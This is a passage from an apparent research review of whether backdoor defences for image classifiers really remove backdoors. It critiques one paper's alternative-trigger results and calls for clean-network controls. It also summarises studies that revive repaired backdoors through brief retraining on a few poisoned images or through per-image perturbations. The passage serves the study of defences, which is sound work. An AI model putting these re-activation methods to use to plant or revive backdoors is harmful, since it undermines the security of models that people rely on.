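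The paper's introduction gives success rates above 90% for the alternative triggers after defence, but none of the eight figures for BAN and NAD is that high. Rates above 90% appear in a further experiment, which retrained networks on the alternative triggers instead of the planted one and then searched for new alternatives. The new alternatives exceeded 90% in 20 of 24 cases when each pixel could change by up to 32/255, but in only 7 when the limit was 8/255. The paper doesn't give the limit for the BAN and NAD results. Its stated default is 8/255, but its main results use 32/255, so the rates in the table are difficult to compare with those from other work.

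Clean networks scored about 10% on the planted triggers for CIFAR-10, 1% for CIFAR-100 and 0.5% for Tiny ImageNet. These figures match the target class's share of each dataset, so Abad and colleagues seem to have left that class in the test. If so, most of the planted triggers in the table had a backdoor success rate near zero after the defence, and the repair worked better than the published figures suggest. The alternative triggers' success rates would also be slightly lower, at about 59% to 86% on the other classes, if those triggers produce the target label on nearly all images of the target class. The gap between planted and alternative triggers remains very large.

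### Surviving backdoor or ordinary weakness

The high rates are evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same search for alternative triggers does much worse on a clean network. Abad and colleagues conclude that their clean networks have no built-in backdoor region, but they tested these networks only with the planted triggers and do not report running the search on them.

Other experiments suggest that the missing figure could be high. The triggers that Eggen and colleagues computed along an internal direction often worked on clean networks too. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to revive backdoors in repaired networks by changing each image differently, by up to 16/255 per pixel. Their first version also worked on a clean network. They suspected it was producing ordinary adversarial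 examples and changed the method to prevent this.

Abad and colleagues' own results give another reason for doubt. They ran a targeted version of PGD, which looks for any small change that produces the attacker's label and pays no attention to internal features. These are the results for unrepaired ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 for PGD:

| Backdoor | Success rate of the planted trigger | Success rate of targeted PGD |
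|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30% | 98.18% |
| Blend | 83.98% | 96.99% |
| WaNet | 60.29% | 99.07% |
| Input-Aware | 88.32% | 22.34% |

PGD, which computes a separate change for each image, did best on the network with the weakest backdoor and worst on one with a strong backdoor. If per-image changes succeeded mainly by exploiting the backdoor, we might expect them to do best where the backdoor is strongest. Four networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that success with per-image changes is a poor measure of how well a backdoor works.

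When PGD could produce any wrong label, the attacker's label was among the least common results. In the WaNet network it accounted for 1.03%, whereas an even spread over the nine wrong labels would give about 11%. This gives no sign that poisoning made the attacker's label easier to reach with small changes. However, Abad and colleagues point out that such a search stops at the nearest wrong label, so it can miss a backdoor that lies further away.

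The researchers accept that a high success rate alone can't distinguish the backdoor from an unrelated shortcut to the same label, so they designed their search for alternative triggers to favour the backdoor. It does this mainly by looking for triggers that move the network's internal features in the same direction as the planted trigger. To find that direction, they average the features over clean images and over the same images with the planted trigger, and take the difference. They argue that an alternative trigger that moves features the same way should be using the same mechanism.

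Two experiments support this. In the first, they took 100 CIFAR-10 images and moved their features along the direction inside a network with a BadNets backdoor. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. In every setting of the second experiment, their search produced changes that followed the direction more closely than those from targeted PGD.

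The first experiment shows that the direction leads to the attacker's label, at least in an unrepaired network. It doesn't show that the direction is specific to the backdoor. Any change that makes a network predict "airplane" has to raise that label's score, and a clean network also has internal directions that do this. The second result is partly built in, because the search rewards changes that follow the direction. Abad and colleagues also report that plain PGD reached broadly similar alignment. They take this as a sign that both searches end up in the backdoor region, but we would equally expect it if the direction mostly represented the target class.

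Running the same search on a clean network, with the same limit on each pixel, would largely show whether the alternative triggers work because of the poisoning. If they succeed on 81% of images in a repaired network and 80% in a clean one, the repair may have removed the whole backdoor. If they succeed on only 15% in the clean network, most of the 81% probably comes from something the poisoning left behind. Finding a single patch that works across many images in a repaired network, when no comparable search can find one in a clean network, would be stronger evidence of such a remnant. Abad and colleagues leave single patches to future work and say that one effective across many inputs and models would be the strongest evidence for their view.

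### Backdoors that return after a defence

The clearest evidence that a backdoor can survive a repair comes from retraining repaired networks on a few poisoned images, in a test that includes a clean-network control. Min and colleagues took networks that five defences had repaired, all with low success rates on the planted trigger, and retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The original poisoning had used more than 100 times as many poisoned images, so a CIFAR-10 network with 10% of its training data poisoned was retrained on fewer than 50. After five passes through the 1,000 images, the backdoor was back. The success rate recovered to an average of roughly 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, two of the best defences.

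Clean networks that went through the same retraining kept a low success rate, so the repaired networks must have retained something from the original poisoning that made the trigger easy to relearn. The pattern held across three image datasets, several architectures and different poisoning fractions.

This test changes the network's weights, so it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the repaired network as it stands. The danger is greatest when someone later fine-tunes the network on data that an attacker can influence. The test also uses only the original trigger, so it doesn't directly measure whether other triggers work.

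One repair held when Min and colleagues tried to bring the backdoor back. They had retrained the poisoned network on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and the success rate stayed low. This is essentially the trigger-aware unlearning that Abad and colleagues found inadequate, but both results can be right. Unlearning may thoroughly remove the response to the planted trigger but leave the network open to other triggers for the same backdoor. Or it may remove the backdoor altogether, in which case the per-image search is finding weaknesses that any network has. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same search on a clean network, a control that is missing.

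Min and colleagues also tried to revive the backdoor by altering each image rather than the network's weights. Their first version also fooled a clean network, so they penalised changes that fooled a stand-in for a clean network, which was one repaired with the real trigger. They then tested the attack on both repaired and clean networks, and report that it can reactivate backdoors in repaired networks that had seemed safe.

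*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduces a score for how much of a backdoor remains in a model after a defence, and finds remnants in defended models. It also shows that an attacker can revive these backdoors at test time, both in image classifiers and in models that match images with text. The attack works less well if the defender adds random noise to each query.

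*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a more mixed result on German traffic signs. The attacker could query the repaired network without limit, see its output probabilities, and add a separate change to each triggered image. The paper's own defence kept the revived success rate below 50% in half of the tested scenarios. Shared Adversarial Unlearning, the defence by Wei and colleagues, resisted slightly better. But the three defences tested differed little in how often the network still gave the correct label, so the advantage of Shared Adversarial Unlearning may not extend to other errors.

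The TrojAI programme was similarly cautious about repair in general. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because the methods the programme tried can reduce the threat but can't guarantee that the network is clean.
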